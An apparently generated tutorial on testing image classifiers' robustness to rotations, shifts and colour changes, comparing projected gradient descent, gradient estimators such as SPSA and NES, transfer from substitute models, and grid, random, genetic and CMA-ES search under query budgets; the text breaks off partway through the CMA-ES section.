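# Black-box robustness testing by searching over input transformations: projected gradient descent and stochastic search

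## What the test does and what access it needs

Robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, a model that recognizes a dog in a photograph should still recognize it when the camera is tilted slightly. Automated methods treat the tilt as a number and search for the value at which the model does worst. In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. One search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves step by step in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. Another, stochastic search, draws candidate settings at random, and some versions learn from earlier draws.

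### From a classifier to a search problem

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image, represented as a list of brightness and colour values, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, define a classifier as a function from a vector of pixel values to one of k classes, with parameters, usually called weights, that are adjusted during training.

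A loss function turns the probabilities and the correct label into one number that measures how badly the model did. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the network's layers, which requires access to the weights.

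Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe the test as the same kind of optimisation turned around: hold the weights fixed, and change the input so that the loss goes up. For a test that transforms the input, the problem reads

maximise L(f(T(x; θ)), y) over all θ in Θ

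where x is the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. T is the transform, a function that changes the image in a set way, and θ stands for the few numbers or choices that control it. Θ is the allowed set: the values of θ that the tester permits, on the understanding that the right answer stays the same throughout.

The tester is looking for wrong answers, and the loss is only a proxy for them. If the correct label gets a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one gets 0.45, the model's answer is wrong and the loss is 0.92. If the correct label gets 0.35 and the rest is spread thinly over many other labels, the answer is still right, even though the loss is higher, at 1.05. Some searches therefore use the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the margin is negative.

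Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied what has become the standard example, a rotation combined with a shift. The transform turns the image about its centre by an angle φ and then moves it by δu pixels sideways and δv pixels up or down. With the centre as the origin, the pixel at (u, v) goes to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + δu

v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + δv

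The transformation has three parameters, θ = (φ, δu, δv). The allowed set is a box, with angles up to 30 degrees either way and shifts up to roughly 10% of the image in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs 32 pixels wide, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a much larger collection whose pictures the study used at 299 pixels. For example, rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 30 degrees and shifting it 3 pixels along u moves the pixel at (10, 0), measured from the centre, to about (11.7, 5). Since 11.7 is not a whole pixel, the program blends neighbouring values. It fills the corners left empty by the rotation with black.

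### A few parameters instead of thousands

Much of the literature on robustness studies attacks that change every pixel separately, with a cap on how much each value may change. This requires choosing 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, one per pixel and colour channel, and 268,203 for a 299-by-299 ImageNet image. The rotation-and-shift test requires only three, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, whatever the size of the image.

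With so few parameters, a tester can search them almost exhaustively. Engstrom and colleagues laid a grid over the box, with 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, and ran the classifier on all 775 combinations. A per-pixel grid with two values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers would need 2 to the power 3,072 runs. The 775 points also seem to come close to the true worst case. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used the same grid, compared it with a 7,500-point grid in some of its experiments, and found that the larger grid lowered accuracy only slightly further. This makes the problem unusually good for comparing search methods, because their results can be checked against a nearly exhaustive search.

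Per-pixel changes are also contrived because someone has to compute them, whereas cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre without an attacker. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images of the runway, and based the range of camera roll on flight conditions. Roll of up to 5 degrees represents ordinary crosswind and light turbulence, 10 to 15 degrees represents heavy turbulence, and airliners rarely bank beyond 30 degrees. The problem has the same form as for a classifier, except that the loss is the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions, and an error above 1,000 metres counts as a failure.

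A network that withstands per-pixel changes can still do badly on this test. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to withstand per-pixel changes. It classified 1.20% of the digits correctly at every point of the rotation-and-shift grid, compared with 26.02% for an ordinarily trained network.

### Worst case and average

Average accuracy under random transforms is the share of images the model gets right when each image gets a randomly drawn setting. Worst-case accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed setting. An image the model gets wrong at one setting in ten adds 0.9 on average to the first count and nothing to the second.

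Grid search can reveal much lower accuracy than random sampling. Engstrom and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier has 92.62% accuracy on unmodified images, 60.93% under random rotations and shifts, and 2.80% when a grid search finds the worst rotation and shift for each image. The corresponding figures for ImageNet are 75.96%, 63.39% and 31.42%. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies almost every image under some small rotation and shift, but someone who tested one random rotation and shift per image would conclude that it had lost only about a third of its accuracy.

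Average accuracy is easy to estimate because random draws converge on it, but estimating worst-case accuracy requires searching each image for a transformation setting that causes a misclassification. Finding one such setting is enough to show that the model is not robust on that image, but a search can miss settings that exist. The worst-case accuracy measured by a search is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

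### Three levels of access

The information a search can use depends on the tester's access to the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. The weights matter most for the search because they let the tester compute gradients. In NIST's black-box category, the tester can send inputs and read predictions but has little or no other knowledge of the system. NIST divides this category by the type of output the tester receives. Score-based access returns the model's probabilities or similar confidence scores, while label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, returns only the final answer.

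Some real products return scores, while others return only labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued for studying the label-only case because deployed applications rarely expose scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that one commercial image filter returned a probability, Google's Cloud Vision service gave scores that did not sum to one for a few top labels, and Google Photos showed only labels. A more recent target, the decision model Jev, returns a probability for each answer option. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used those probabilities to search over rotation angle, perspective and other image changes. They state their problem as the same maximisation over θ in an allowed set.

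An attack can need many more queries when it has access only to the top label instead of the scores. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with per-pixel changes, trying to force a particular wrong label each time. When they could read all the probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, they succeeded on 90%, and the median rose to 2.7 million. These query counts don't carry over to a search over three parameters, because the attack had hundreds of thousands of dimensions to search and a harder goal than causing any error. Labels are still less informative in the smaller search, because without scores the tester can't tell which of two correctly classified settings came closer to a failure.

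Label-only access limits purely random search the least, because that search only needs to draw transformation settings and check whether any of them changes the answer. Methods that move towards promising settings need a graded signal, and when they only see labels they have to use extra queries to build one.

### What PGD means in a black-box test

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a step along the gradient of the loss and, if the step has left the allowed set, returns to the nearest point inside it. (It is called "descent" because optimisers usually minimise, but here the steps increase the loss.) In its ordinary form, PGD is a white-box method, because computing the gradients requires the model's weights. A comparison of "PGD versus stochastic search" for black-box testing must therefore mean one of three things, which differ in what they require of the tester.

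A developer who owns the model can run ordinary PGD with true gradients alongside the black-box methods, as a reference for how much inside knowledge helps. Theau and Ducoffe compare a white-box gradient attack with random search and a black-box global optimiser in this way. The standard program that turns runway corners into a position has no usable gradient, so even with full access they had to replace it with a version that does. For transforms, the white-box result is not a safe upper limit on what an outsider could find, because gradient steps can do worse than random draws.

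The tester can also get gradients from a substitute, a different model for the same task that the tester trains or borrows. The tester runs PGD on the substitute and tries the resulting angle and shifts on the real target. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists this transfer-based strategy and querying the target as the two ways to attack a black box. Transfer needs very few queries to the target, perhaps one per candidate, unless the tester also queries the target to train the substitute. It depends on both models failing on the same transformed inputs, and Ilyas and colleagues note that failures found on a substitute do not always transfer, especially when the aim is a specific wrong label.

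The remaining option is to estimate the gradient from queries. If turning the image one degree further lowers the probability of the correct label, the loss rises in that direction, and a few such comparisons give an approximate gradient without access to the weights. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD on such estimates. With a budget of L queries and N queries per estimate, the search gets L/N steps. Rotation and shift have only three parameters, so checking each one once on either side takes 6 queries, and 300 queries allow 50 steps. The same scheme applied to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image would use 6,144 queries on its first step. Of the three options, this one is the most direct alternative to stochastic search, since both use the same outputs and the same query budget.

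### Queries, budgets and success rates

A query is one run of the model on one input. The query budget is the largest number of queries a search may spend on one input. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) counts an attempt as a failure if it has not succeeded within that budget. Searches have budgets because queries cost money and take time, and services limit how fast they accept them. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand predictions. At that rate, the 775-point grid costs $1.86 per image, and a 2.7-million-query attack costs about $6,500.

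Attack success rate is the share of inputs for which the search finds a failure, counting only inputs that the model first answered correctly. Zeng and colleagues define it this way for Jev. Without that restriction, the rate would include mistakes the model makes anyway. Worst-case accuracy equals the accuracy on unchanged images multiplied by the share of attempts that failed, provided the unchanged image is among the settings tried. The CIFAR-10 fall from 92.62% to 2.80% corresponds to a success rate of 97%, and the ImageNet fall corresponds to a success rate of about 59%.

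An attack's success rate is only meaningful alongside the number of queries it was allowed. *ADBA* (2024), a study of label-only attacks on individual pixels, reports that its best variant succeeded on more than 99.3% of images with 10,000 queries and roughly 90% with 1,000. An older method, RayS, succeeded on around 80% with 1,000 queries. RayS could well appear to be the stronger method if it were allowed 10,000 queries and ADBA only 1,000.

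Giving every method the same number of iterations is not enough either. The variant of ADBA that needed fewer queries in total took more iterations, but each iteration used fewer queries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem when comparing 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. Some use two passes through the model per iteration, and others restart or adjust their settings during the run. *AttackBench* therefore counts every forward pass, which produces an output, and every backward pass, which produces a gradient, and stops each attack at the same total.

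By that count, Engstrom and colleagues allowed PGD 200 steps per image, or about 400 passes. Their simplest random method, which draws ten settings and keeps the worst, used 10 passes. If PGD had found more failures, it would have been unclear whether the gradients or the fortyfold larger budget was the cause.

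## Projected gradient descent over transform parameters

PGD starts from one setting of the transform, say a rotation of 5 degrees with no shift, and repeats a single update:

θ ← Π(θ + α·g)

Here θ is the current setting, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the allowed set. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the same update for per-pixel changes.

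### From the loss back to the angle

Backpropagation shows how fast the loss changes with each pixel value of the transformed image. The tester needs to know how fast it changes with the angle and the shifts, and the chain rule connects the two:

∂L/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂x′ᵢ/∂θⱼ)

where x′ᵢ is the i-th value of the transformed image x′ = T(x; θ). For a CIFAR-10 image the sum has 3,072 terms for each parameter. The first factor in each term requires the model's weights. The second depends only on the transform, which the tester controls.

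The second factor is useful only if pixel values change smoothly with the parameter. A program that rotates an image usually works backwards: for each pixel of the new image, it computes which point of the old image should land there and reads the brightness at that point. If it simply copies the nearest pixel, a tiny rotation usually changes nothing and the derivative is zero. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, showed how to get usable gradients from bilinear interpolation, which blends the four pixels around the point. At the point (s, t) the new value is

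V = Σ Uₙₘ · max(0, 1 − |s − m|) · max(0, 1 − |t − n|)

where Uₙₘ is the brightness in row n and column m, and the sum runs over all pixels. Engstrom and colleagues used this method for their rotations and shifts.

A point at position 11.7 along a row lies between a pixel of brightness 40 at position 11 and one of brightness 100 at position 12. The blended value is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82, and it rises by 60 for each pixel the point moves right. Shifting the image right moves the point left, so the derivative with respect to the shift is −60. For a rotation, the program multiplies the brightness slope by how fast the point moves as the angle changes. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels per degree, and the centre doesn't move.

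These slopes hold only over a very short distance. The value 60 comes from pixels 11 and 12, and it changes abruptly once the point passes position 12. The derivative is undefined at the crossing, so Jaderberg and colleagues use a sub-gradient, one of the values that would be valid there. On a 299-pixel ImageNet image, rotating by 0.6 degrees moves a point near the edge about 1.6 pixels, too far for the original slope to be reliable. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) reports a related problem, that bilinear sampling does not account for the size of the transform and networks that rely on it perform worse when the scale changes a lot.

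Colour changes have simpler derivatives. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) defines a brightness change as adding δ to every pixel value and a contrast change as multiplying every value by δ, with the results clipped to between 0 and 1. Each pixel's derivative with respect to δ is therefore 1 for brightness and the original pixel value for contrast, or zero where the pixel is clipped.

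A system with more stages needs a derivative for each of them. In Theau and Ducoffe's runway system, the chain of derivatives runs from the position error back through the estimated position, the runway corners, the choice among candidate detections, and the image to the camera roll. They replaced the standard solver with a differentiable one, whose median error was 69.9 metres against the standard solver's 69.6 when both received the true corners, and 238.0 against 201.3 when both received the detector's corners. The system keeps the detection with the highest confidence, so the position error can jump at the angle where a different detection becomes the most confident. The gradient is computed only for the current detection, so it can't be used to predict the jump.

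### Projection, step sizes and angles that wrap round

When the allowed set is a box, projection clips each parameter separately. If the rotation limit is 30 degrees and a step leads to 34, the search continues from 30, and the shifts keep their new values. Sets of other shapes need different rules; if the total distance shifted is limited to 3 pixels, for example, the program would have to reduce the two shifts together.

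The step size α matters more for transform parameters than for pixels because the parameters have different units. The gradient is in loss per degree for the angle and loss per pixel for the shifts, so a single α can't suit both. Even switching the angle from degrees to radians makes the slope 57.3 times larger and the range 57.3 times smaller, so the same α moves the angle about 3,300 times as far. The usual remedy is to measure every parameter as a fraction of its range. Engstrom and colleagues set the step size to 0.01 times the range, which is 0.6 degrees for the angle and 0.06 pixels for a shift on CIFAR-10. If every step has that length, crossing a parameter's full range takes 100 steps, and they ran 200.

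Hsiung and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient, so each parameter moves up or down by exactly α, however small the slope. If the slope is exactly zero, the parameter does not move.

Some parameters, such as the rotation angles of an object that can face any direction, wrap around. Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree give almost the same pose, but clipping to a range of 0 to 360 prevents the search from stepping directly between them. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for poses of 3D objects that image classifiers get wrong. They replaced each angle with the pair (cos φ, sin φ), which the search can change freely, and used the function atan2 to convert the pair back into an angle. This lets the search pass through 360 degrees but adds one parameter per angle, so a pose with three positions and three angles takes nine numbers instead of six.

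*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the pair works because a small turn always changes it by a small amount, whereas a plain angle jumps between 0 and 360 degrees. *Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)* (2024) explains that this approach doesn't remove every jump for full 3D rotations, because some representations describe the same rotation in two ways. For example, a quarter turn about one axis is also a reverse quarter turn about the opposite axis. These jumps don't affect a search limited to 30 degrees either way, because the search stops at the ends of the range instead of wrapping around.

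### How the start decides the result

A small made-up example shows what the update does. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, so it is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.69. The only parameter is an angle φ between −30 and 30 degrees, and the loss is the larger of two hills:

- a high hill, 1.5 − 0.005(φ + 20)², with its peak of 1.5 at −20 degrees
- a low hill, 0.6 − 0.001(φ − 10)², with its peak of 0.6 at 10 degrees

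The hills meet at −5 degrees. The gradient is −0.01(φ + 20) to the left of this point and −0.002(φ − 10) to the right. At −6 degrees the gradient is −0.14, so with α = 50, a search that starts there moves 7 degrees to the left in its first step. At −4 degrees the gradient is 0.028, and the first step is 1.4 degrees to the right.

| Steps taken | Angle, starting at −6° | Loss | Angle, starting at −4° | Loss |
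|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.52 | −4.0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −13.0 | 1.26 | −2.6 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −16.5 | 1.44 | −1.3 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −18.3 | 1.48 | −0.2 | 0.50 |

The two searches start 2 degrees apart, and both use exact gradients. The first finds a failure on its first step. The second climbs to 10 degrees and stops there with a loss of 0.6, and the model's answer stays correct throughout.

If the step size is too large, the search can fail to settle at the peak even on the right hill. With α = 200, the search from −6 degrees jumps to −34, which the projection changes to −30. It then alternates between −10 and −30. Both angles are failures here, but on a narrower hill the search could step over the failures entirely.

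The standard remedy for a bad start is to rerun the search from another random setting. In this example, starting points in 25 of the 60 degrees lead to the high hill, so a single run succeeds 42% of the time, and three runs all miss it 20% of the time. However, the model fails at every angle from −30 to about −7.3, which is 38% of the range, so one random draw is almost as likely to find a failure as a whole run of PGD.

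PGD has a better reputation than this example suggests, but that reputation comes from its use on per-pixel changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts the original argument for the method, that runs from many random starts kept reaching similarly high losses. Where that holds, it hardly matters which local maximum a run reaches. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift for a few images, they found many local maxima with low loss, and on MNIST they also found large flat regions.

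### Estimating the gradient from queries

Central differences measure the slope along one parameter at a time:

gⱼ ≈ [L(θ + h·eⱼ) − L(θ − h·eⱼ)] / 2h

where h is a small distance and eⱼ changes only parameter j. Each parameter needs two queries, so d parameters need 2d queries a step. A one-sided version compares each changed setting with the current one and needs only d + 1, as *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* (2017) notes, but it's less accurate on a curved loss.

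For rotation and shift, a run of 200 steps at 6 queries each uses 1,200 queries, more than the 775 in Engstrom and colleagues' grid. One-sided differences would still need 800. On CIFAR-10, the grid covers the entire box at intervals of 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels, while the gradient search follows a single path toward one local maximum of the loss.

The comparison is a little unfair to PGD, which could take fewer, longer steps. Forty steps of 5% of the range would use 240 queries, and three such runs would use 720, about as many as the grid. Either search can also stop as soon as any query returns a wrong answer, including a query made only to measure a slope. Adding parameters shifts the comparison in PGD's favor. With six parameters, 200 steps of central differences use 2,400 queries, while a grid with only five values per parameter has 15,625 points.

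Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall, in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, presents as a method for difficult problems with many variables, changes all the parameters at once. It draws a vector Δ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes

gⱼ ≈ [L(θ + c·Δ) − L(θ − c·Δ)] / (2c·Δⱼ)

with c playing the part of h. This takes two queries a step whatever the number of parameters.

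A single SPSA estimate is rough. Suppose the true slopes, with each parameter measured as a fraction of its range, are (4, 1, −2). If Δ is (1, −1, 1), the measured difference is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and the estimate is (1, −1, 1), which has the wrong sign for two of the three parameters. The other possible draws, treating Δ and −Δ as the same pair, give (7, 7, −7), (3, 3, 3) and (5, −5, −5). The average of all four estimates is the true gradient, (4, 1, −2). Each estimate also points uphill, or at worst level, if c is small enough that the loss is approximately linear.

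However, averaging all four pairs takes 8 queries, and central differences would have given the same answer with 6. SPSA saves queries by taking many rough steps instead of a few accurate ones, and with three parameters it can save at most a factor of three. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the maximum is a factor of 3,072, so SPSA matters much more for per-pixel attacks.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) average several random directions before each step. The version that Ilyas and colleagues used draws m directions εₖ from a bell-shaped distribution and tries each one both ways:

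g ≈ (1 / 2σm) · Σₖ [L(θ + σ·εₖ) − L(θ − σ·εₖ)] · εₖ

where σ sets how far the trial settings spread. The result estimates the slope of the loss averaged over a cloud of nearby settings, which smooths out small bumps. It costs 2m queries a step. According to *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018), it makes little difference to the success of per-pixel attacks whether the directions come from a bell-shaped distribution, as in NES, or have entries of ±1, as in SPSA.

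| Method | Queries per step, d parameters | Queries per step, d = 3 | 200 steps, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central differences | 2d | 6 | 1,200 |
| One-sided differences | d + 1 | 4 | 800 |
| SPSA, one pair | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| NES, four pairs | 8 | 8 | 1,600 |

Park and Park (2026), in *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared these estimators on a search with three parameters. The models they tested label the parts of objects represented as 3D point clouds, and perform poorly when the object is rotated. The search looks for a rotation that restores the model's confidence, and is scored by the share of lost performance it recovers, relative to the best pose available. With about 300 queries and three restarts, central differences recovered 17%, NES 18% and SPSA 27%, while random search recovered 53%.

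Poor gradient estimates are only part of the explanation. In a separate comparison, exact gradients with three restarts recovered about 30%, against 52% for an evolutionary search. Increasing gradient ascent's budget from 32 to 8,192 evaluations raised its overlap score (how well the predicted parts match the true ones) only from 0.509 to 0.528. The searches were apparently getting stuck on low peaks, as in the two-hill example. However, Park and Park searched all 3D rotations for the setting where the model does best, rather than for failures, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many failures each method would find in a 30-degree box.

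### Borrowing gradients from a substitute model

If the tester runs PGD on a substitute model instead, testing ten candidate settings on the target takes ten queries, however many steps the search took. This is worthwhile only if the target fails on those ten settings more often than it would on ten random ones.

Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy when attacked through a substitute model, even though a direct attack could make it fail on every image. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust.

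High transfer rates can also be misleading. Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the object poses misclassified by Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, also fooled AlexNet, and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50. But for the median object tested, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of random poses correctly. If the other two classifiers are about as inaccurate, nearly any pose would have fooled them. The 75.5% transfer rate to YOLOv3, an object detector, is hard to interpret for the same reason. A transfer rate is more informative when compared with how often the same target model fails on random transform settings.

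### Where the estimates break down

Rounding can make the estimated gradient zero even where the true gradient is not. In the two-hill example, a tester at −4 degrees with h = 0.1 would compare the probabilities of the correct label at −4.1 and −3.9 degrees, which are 0.6695 and 0.6658. A service that reports two decimal places returns 0.67 for both, so the estimated gradient is zero and the search does not move.

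Noise has a similar effect because dividing by a small distance magnifies it. If each loss reading can be off by 0.005, the slope measured with h = 0.1 can be off by 0.05, which is more than the true slope of 0.028. With h = 2 degrees, the error is at most 0.0025. Researchers' choices of h vary widely. Alcorn and colleagues put their two settings 0.001 apart for every parameter, while Park and Park moved 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) in each direction.

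A large h gives the average slope over a wide interval instead of the local slope, which sometimes helps. At −4 degrees with h = 2, the search compares the loss at −6 degrees (0.52) with the loss at −2 degrees (0.456). The estimated gradient is −0.016, so the search moves left towards the high hill, whereas the exact gradient would have moved it to the right. With α = 50, the third pair of queries includes −9.2 degrees, which is a failure.

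Uesato and colleagues point to this difference between exact gradients and estimates made over a finite distance. Such estimates are also useful against models whose exact gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. An earlier evaluation had reported 75% accuracy under attack for PixelDefend, a defence against per-pixel changes, and Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack reduced that to below 10%. But an estimate made over a large distance can just as easily miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range, and the tester can't know in advance which distance is right.

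In a flat region, all the readings are the same, so no choice of estimator helps much. Some flatness comes from the loss function, because when the model is almost certain, its probabilities barely change even if the raw scores behind them do. Uesato and colleagues therefore use the margin between raw scores, which they say is easier to optimise. A tester who sees probabilities can recover the same margin by subtracting the logarithm of the highest wrong probability from the logarithm of the correct one, unless the service rounds the wrong one down to zero.

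When a tester sees only labels, the search has almost no slope to follow, because the label stays the same until it suddenly changes. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score by adding random noise to an image many times and averaging how highly the target label ranked. Their attack started with an image that already had the wrong label they wanted and moved towards the original, so it could track that label from the start. A tester looking for any failure has no such starting point. If the tester tries 20 slightly different angles and all 20 answers are right, the average shows no slope, and if one is wrong, the search has already succeeded. The averaged score can help find the smallest angle that causes a failure, but it can't guide the search to a first failure.

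Transforms with discrete settings have no slope to estimate. JPEG quality, which controls how heavily a program compresses an image, is normally a whole number from 1 to 100. Moving from 80 to 80.4 changes nothing, and comparing 79 with 81 may not predict what happens at 85, because compression rounds the image data differently at each setting. A tester can treat the setting as continuous and round it before each query, or replace the compression step with a smooth approximation, though failures found on the approximation then need checking on the real one. Mirroring an image is even less suited to PGD because it has only two settings. The safest way to keep PGD is to run a separate search over the continuous parameters for each combination of discrete settings. With ten quality levels, mirroring on or off, and 240 queries per run, this takes 4,800 queries per image.

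## Grid, random and evolutionary search

A search can work without gradients, and so without a differentiable transform, by trying different transform settings and comparing the results. Some methods choose all the settings in advance, while others use earlier results to decide which to try next.

### Settings chosen in advance

Grid search takes a list of values for each parameter, runs the model on every combination, and keeps the setting with the highest loss. The number of queries is the product of the list lengths, so each added parameter multiplies it. Park and Park used a 13-by-13 grid for two tilt angles, which takes 169 queries. A third angle with 13 values would raise that to 2,197.

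A grid can't find failures that lie between its points. Engstrom and colleagues' grid has 31 angles and five values for each shift, which on CIFAR-10 are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. If a model fails only when the sideways shift is between 0.2 and 1.3 pixels, the grid misses the failure. Halving the spacing of all three parameters would catch it, but would take 4,941 queries instead of 775.

Worst-of-k draws k settings at random from the allowed set and keeps the one with the highest loss. With 775 draws, it tries 775 different sideways shifts instead of five. It is also easy to extend, since 50 more draws after the first 100 are as good as 150 from the start. But random points cluster by chance and leave gaps. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes Halton and Sobol sequences, which cover a space more evenly than random draws. The paper uses them inside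 a more elaborate search, but a tester could also use them alone.

Because no setting depends on an earlier answer, a tester can send all the queries at once. If each query takes a second and the service accepts 100 at a time, 775 queries take about 8 seconds instead of 13 minutes. But a tester who sends them all together can't save queries by stopping at the first failure.

A coarse scan can also provide the starting point for another method. For rotations about a vertical axis, Park and Park tried 16 angles and then took 15 SPSA steps from the best one, using two queries per step and 46 in total.

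### Keeping and perturbing the best setting

The simplest search that learns from its results keeps the best setting found so far and tries random changes to it. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, used a version known as the (1+1) evolution strategy, for its one parent and one offspring. Each new candidate is

θ′ = θ + σz

where z is a random vector from a bell-shaped distribution and σ sets the typical size of the change. If the candidate has a higher loss, it replaces θ.

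The search adjusts σ by the one-fifth rule, increasing it if more than a fifth of recent candidates were improvements and decreasing it otherwise. For example, it can multiply σ by 1.5 after each success and divide it by 1.107 after each failure, so that four failures cancel one success.

In the two-hill example, exact gradient ascent from −4 degrees always climbed the low hill. On its first draw, a (1+1) search from the same angle with σ = 5 degrees has a 40% chance of moving to the high hill and a 26% chance of finding a failure. It can still get stuck at the low peak at 10 degrees, where only a jump of at least 16.6 degrees to the left would raise the loss. The chance of drawing such a jump is about 1 in 2,200, and repeated unsuccessful draws make it even less likely by shrinking σ.

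Meunier and colleagues got better results when they drew z from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values much more often. With the same scale of 5 degrees and angles clipped at −30, the chance of escaping the low peak rises to about 9% per draw.

### Genetic search

A genetic search keeps a population of settings and combines parts of the better ones. It suits problems where the tester must choose which transforms to apply, in what order, and how strongly.

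In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) searched over ordered lists of colour transforms. They combined ten types of transform with various strengths to get 211 options, such as a 6% increase in brightness. With repeats allowed, there are about 9.4 million possible lists of three options and about 418 billion lists of five.

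Applying the same transforms in a different order can change the result. Solarizing, for example, inverts every pixel value above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 128 and a pixel has the value 100. Brightening by half raises it to 150, and solarizing then inverts it to 105. If solarizing comes first, the pixel stays at 100, and brightening then raises it to 150.

Each generation of Volpi and Murino's search has three stages:

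- **Selection** draws parents at random, with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by the model's accuracy under each list. A list that leaves accuracy at 30% is three times as likely to become a parent as one that leaves it at 90%.
- **Crossover** cuts two parents at the same random position and swaps the ends. Cutting (brighten, solarize, add red) and (sharpen, greyscale, add blue) after the first transform gives (brighten, greyscale, add blue) and (sharpen, solarize, add red).
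- **Mutation** replaces each transform with a random one from the 211 options, with a probability of 10%. About 27% of three-item lists therefore change in at least one place.

These operations don't need a distance or a slope between two settings, so they work with categorical choices. The list could also hold a JPEG quality level or a choice between mirrored and unmirrored. But this kind of mutation doesn't use distances where they exist and would be useful. An item that brightens by 6% is no more likely to mutate into a slightly larger brightening than into greyscale. For a parameter such as an angle, a tester could add a second kind of mutation that makes small changes.

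Volpi and Murino searched for one list of transformations that lowers accuracy across a whole dataset, rather than the worst list for each image. In their MNIST experiment, each evaluation ran the model on 1,000 digits. The search evaluated ten lists in each of 100 rounds, including the initial population, for a total of 1,000 evaluations, or a million queries.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES is designed for continuous parameters. Hansen and Ostermeier (2001), in *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*, introduced the method, whose name stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It draws each generation of settings from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards the settings with the highest losses:

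θ ~ N(μ, σ²C)

Here μ is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and the covariance matrix C describes its shape. If C is the identity matrix, the cloud is round. Other values stretch it along some directions, including diagonal ones. For example, if clockwise rotations work best together with upward shifts, the search can adapt C to stretch the cloud along that diagonal.

With d parameters, C contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 6 for rotation and shift but about 4.7 million for the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The full method is therefore much easier to use on transform parameters than on pixels.

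Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, recommends 4 + 3 ln d candidates per generation for d parameters, with the second term rounded down. This gives 7 candidates for three parameters and 10 for ten. The search runs the model on every candidate, ranks them by loss, and updates the cloud. The version described here uses only the better candidates for the update, while Hansen's default also shrinks the cloud in directions that gave poor results.

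The new centre is a weighted average of the best candidates:

μ′ = Σ wᵢθ₍ᵢ₎

where θ₍₁₎ has the highest loss, θ₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and decrease with rank.

To update the size of the cloud, the search keeps a running record, p, of recent moves of the centre. With s = (μ′ − μ)/σ as the latest move,

p ← (1 − a)p + √(a(2 − a)W) · C^(−1/2)s

σ ← σ · exp[(a/b)(|p|/E − 1)]

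where a and b are fixed constants, W is 1/Σwᵢ², and E is the length p would have on average if the ranking were random. If successive moves point the same way, p becomes long and σ increases. If they cancel each other out, p becomes short and σ decreases.

The shape update uses a second record of moves, q, this time without the C^(−1/2) factor:

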